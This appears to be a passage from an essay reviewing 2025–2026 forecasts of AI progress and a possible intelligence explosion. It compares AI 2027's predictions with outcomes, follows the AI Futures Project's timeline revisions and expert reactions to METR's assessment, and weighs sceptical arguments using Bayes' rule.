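Even forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it in 2026. In January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, and by November models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions about what AI would not do that year. One was that no model without special training would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. According to the review, this was already wrong by August, because Anthropic's Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about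 50 hours.

### Where progress was slower than believers expected

Believers in a rapid takeoff have also expected too much. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. He concluded in ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that progress on this measure had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

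The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its first months with what happened:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
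| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best bug-fixing score had been 72% when they wrote the scenario, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. In February they estimated that the measurable predictions overall were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The February estimate was an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%.

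At 65% of the expected pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of the takeoff become 32, and the takeoff takes about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both periods are close to a fast takeoff but exceed its strict limit of one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later than the 65% pace implied, because companies could not keep adding chips and staff so quickly.

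### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since it published the AI 2027 scenario. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

In the next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved earlier instead, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of their reasons came from new measurements showing that time horizons were doubling faster. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone makes the date about six months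 earlier.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found what they called huge weaknesses in the method. They note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

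METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The authors also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

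They estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, this kind of speed-up was one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario. The speed-up may have grown very quickly since then, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, their own model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. To make a new forecast, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But these futures are a small and unusual part of the model's output. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and with that figure the authors would have kept quite different futures. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027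 to mid-2028.

It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes. But we learn little from a date that moves back several years and then forward again within twelve months, except that automated research could come soon.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 accepted. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profit organisations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

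Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, and limited compute came up in 11. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that the models of the time could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

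Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen arguments about AI's limits turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which someone who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to join these companies.

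We can't infer what most AI researchers think from this sample. Ten of the 25 people came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven were included because they had published on the subject.

### What the experts disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the assumptions behind such differences. They used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into 1,943 conclusions and the premises supporting each one. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

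The study compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk by different speakers. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other, mainly because of differing forecasts and claims about causes. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions played a much larger part in debates about AI companions.

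This is mildly encouraging, because time will settle many of the forecasts. But the method depends on language models to infer what speakers leave unsaid, and about 40% of the definitions in the corpus were unstated. If two guests mean different things by "intelligence", the models may misclassify this as a disagreement about causes. The study also covers whether AI is dangerous, which is a wider question than how fast it will improve.

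### Who changed their minds in late 2026

Many prominent researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously before METR's assessment. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, warned that AI might make a year's worth of advances in weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they also called this far from certain and said that limited compute, diminishing returns and slow training runs, among other things, could prevent it.

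Paul Christiano's 2018 essay made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. In November, he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately, according to Constantin (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Superintelligence by late 2027 would leave very little time for the gradual economic speed-up that Christiano predicted in 2018.

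Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he argued for a year and a half that models are much less useful than they seem because they lack basic learning abilities. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that enormous changes might come within months.

We should not count these changes as separate pieces of evidence, because the AI Futures Project names METR's assessment as the biggest reason for its change, and others were reacting to the same document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the changes go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He considers many of the changes belated, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

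Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more sceptical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that software improvements alone would set off an explosion within three years, which Kokotajlo thinks is more than 50% likely. Erdil does not think the evidence shows that AI could make so much progress with a fixed stock of chips and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

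### Low priors and the forecasting record

Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. On this view, self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual, but AI is still heading roughly where they say. Sceptics who accept this concede a lot about the long run but nothing about a fast takeoff, because a forecast can be right about direction and wrong about speed by a factor of ten.

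His first reason for doubt is that a rapid takeoff has a low prior probability, meaning that we should think it unlikely before looking at the specific evidence. Believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and such extraordinary events rarely happen. The tournament gives this argument some support. Assuming no change worked well there, partly because many of the unlikely events in the questions never happened.

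Evidence can overcome a low prior, and Bayes' rule says how much evidence it takes:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if a fast takeoff is coming}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it is not}}$$

Suppose someone starts by giving a fast takeoff a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. Evidence that is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't would raise this to about 7.5%. Raising it to 50% would require evidence that is 49 times as likely.

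The olympiad medal and the Riemann hypothesis are much weaker evidence for an explosion. They count heavily against the view that AI would stall, but Williams already expects rapid progress. Someone who expects rapid progress without an explosion should not find them much more surprising than someone who expects an explosion would. Kokotajlo's good forecasting record has the same limitation.

METR's measured acceleration is more relevant because it concerns the feedback loop itself. But under the believers' own model, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance. If a sceptic would have given it a 1% chance, the measurement favours the believers by less than four to one.

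The prior also depends on the claim. It sounds wildly unlikely that the greatest transformation in history is about to happen, but much less unlikely that AI research will become fully automated if current trends continue for another year or two. Extending trends was also one of the rules that no group of individual forecasters in the tournament could beat. One of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations leads to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. A low prior is therefore a weak objection to automated research, but a stronger one to superintelligence or a transformed world soon afterwards, because neither follows from current trends alone.

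Williams accepts that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, and thinks societies should give this heavy weight when deciding what to do. Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose estimates differed, similarly agreed that a 20% chance of an explosion calls for a serious plan, just as a 50% chance does.
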